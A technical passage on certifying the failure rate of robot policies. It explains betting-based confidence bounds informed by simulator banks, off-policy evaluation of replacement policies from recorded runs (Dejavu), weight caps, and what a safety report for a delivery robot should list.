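If *m* is the true value, the wealth stays at 1 on average, whatever the stakes, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester discards every *m* for which the wealth reaches 20. The remaining values form the certificate, which is valid at 95% confidence even if the tester checks it after every trial and stops when it looks good.

To pass, the delivery robot has to rule out *m* = 5%. If a simulator predicts a failure rate of 1%, the stake that makes wealth grow fastest is −0.84. Each success then multiplies the wealth by 1.04 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2, so a pass takes 73 successes in a row, and each failure adds about 40 trials. If the simulator wrongly predicts 4%, the gambler bets too little and needs 287 successes in a row. If it predicts 10%, the gambler bets the wrong way and loses money. A poor simulator delays or prevents a pass,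 but it can't raise the chance of passing a bad policy above 5%.

Chen and Weng use a bank of simulators, give more weight to those that have predicted real outcomes well so far, and compute the next stake from the weighted mean and variance. Their intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than the baselines' intervals, and 32% narrower with at most 30 trials. These averages leave out SureSim, which applied to only one of the tasks.

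Two of the robot studies replayed old test results that had no matching simulator, and their bank consisted of synthetic distributions with various means and variances. The method still did well, so part of its gain must come from a sensible range of guesses about the score, which a tester could write down without simulating the robot. The method requires independent trials and scores with a known range.

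### Testing a replacement on its predecessor's runs

SureSim and the betting method both need real trials of the policy under test. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, remove this requirement when a safe policy is already at work. Their method, Dejavu, judges a candidate trained in simulation from recorded runs of the current policy. It weights each cost in a run by how much more or less likely the candidate was to take the actions that led to it:

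weight = product over steps of (candidate's probability of the action ÷ current policy's probability of the action)

The average weighted cost equals the candidate's expected cost in the real environment. A betting procedure like the one above bounds this expected cost from the recorded runs, and the candidate replaces the current policy only if the bound is below the limit. The bound uses no simulated data, so it is valid however bad the simulator is. A bad simulator produces worse candidates, which need more data to pass or never pass.

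The weights are the weak point because they multiply over a sequence of actions. If the current policy turns left or right with equal probability and the candidate turns left 60% of the time, a left turn has weight 1.2. After ten left turns the weight is about 6, and after 100 it is about 80 million. Tangri and Calliess therefore assume a known cap on the weights. If the true weights exceed the cap, the method understates the candidate's cost, which is the dangerous direction. One check is the average weight, which should be 1 and falls below 1 when the cap removes something. An action that the current policy never takes has no valid weight, so a policy that always acts the same way in a given state provides no evidence about a candidate that acts differently there.

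The cap also determines how much data the test needs. Suppose a run costs at most 1, the limit is 0.05 and the candidate's true cost is 0.01. Under Tangri and Calliess's formula, a test at 95% confidence then takes at least 140 runs on average if the weights never exceed 1, and about 1,500 if the weights can reach 10. Tangri and Calliess name sample efficiency as the method's main limitation.

Dejavu also covers an unlimited sequence of replacements. It splits a total error probability over all future tests, so that the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays below a fixed value, 10% in the experiments. This requires a safe first policy, candidates tested on data they weren't trained on, independent runs and a real environment that doesn't change. A policy is "safe" here if its expected cost, with later costs counting for less than early ones, is within the limit.

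In three benchmark tasks, with 20 training runs each, Dejavu stayed within its limit and collected more reward than the other safe methods. Training used deliberately optimistic simulators, but the "production" environments were simulations too, so the method has not yet been tested on a physical robot's wear, drift and sensor faults.

None of the three methods helps with a first deployment, such as a new robot in a new warehouse, because there are no real trials and no safe predecessor. Someone still has to decide whether trials with people nearby may begin. A certificate over a set of simulated environments can inform that decision if its radius is based on something that can be measured without the robot, such as floor friction. Once supervised trials begin, the betting method can replace the certificate and use every result.

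Real trials also have model error, because they cover only the place and season in which they were run. The tester can put an ambiguity set around the real environment to allow for later change. Suppose 100 real trials with no failures give an upper bound of 3.0% on the failure rate. A KL radius of 0.005 for changes before next winter raises the bound to 4.8%, and the robot still passes.

### What a report should contain

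The report has to give the inputs as well as the verdict, so that a reader who doubts the radius can redo the calculation with another one. The table shows an entry for the delivery robot when the operator is mainly worried about the noisier sensor.

| Item | Delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Reach the goal in time without a collision; at most 5% of runs may fail |
| Nominal distribution | The simulator's floors, parcels, starting positions and sensor error, with the software version |
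| Set | All distributions of these conditions within the radius, by KL divergence with the simulator second; one draw per run |
| Radius and its source | 0.01, fixed before the rollouts; calibration puts the sensor error's spread at most 10% above the simulated one, a divergence of 0.0097 |
| Confidence | 95%, all of it for sampling error in simulation; the calibration counts as certain |
| Rollouts | 1,000, a number fixed in advance; 10 failures |
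| Policies tried | One, so no correction |
| Result | At most 1.7% in the simulator and 3.8% in the worst case; pass |
| Break-even radius | 0.022, equivalent to a sensor error with a spread about 15% above the simulated one |
| Worst distribution | Every condition in which the robot fails becomes more than twice as common |
| Known exclusions | Forklifts, floors that change during a run, and a warehouse with 30% wet floors, which has a divergence of 0.154 |
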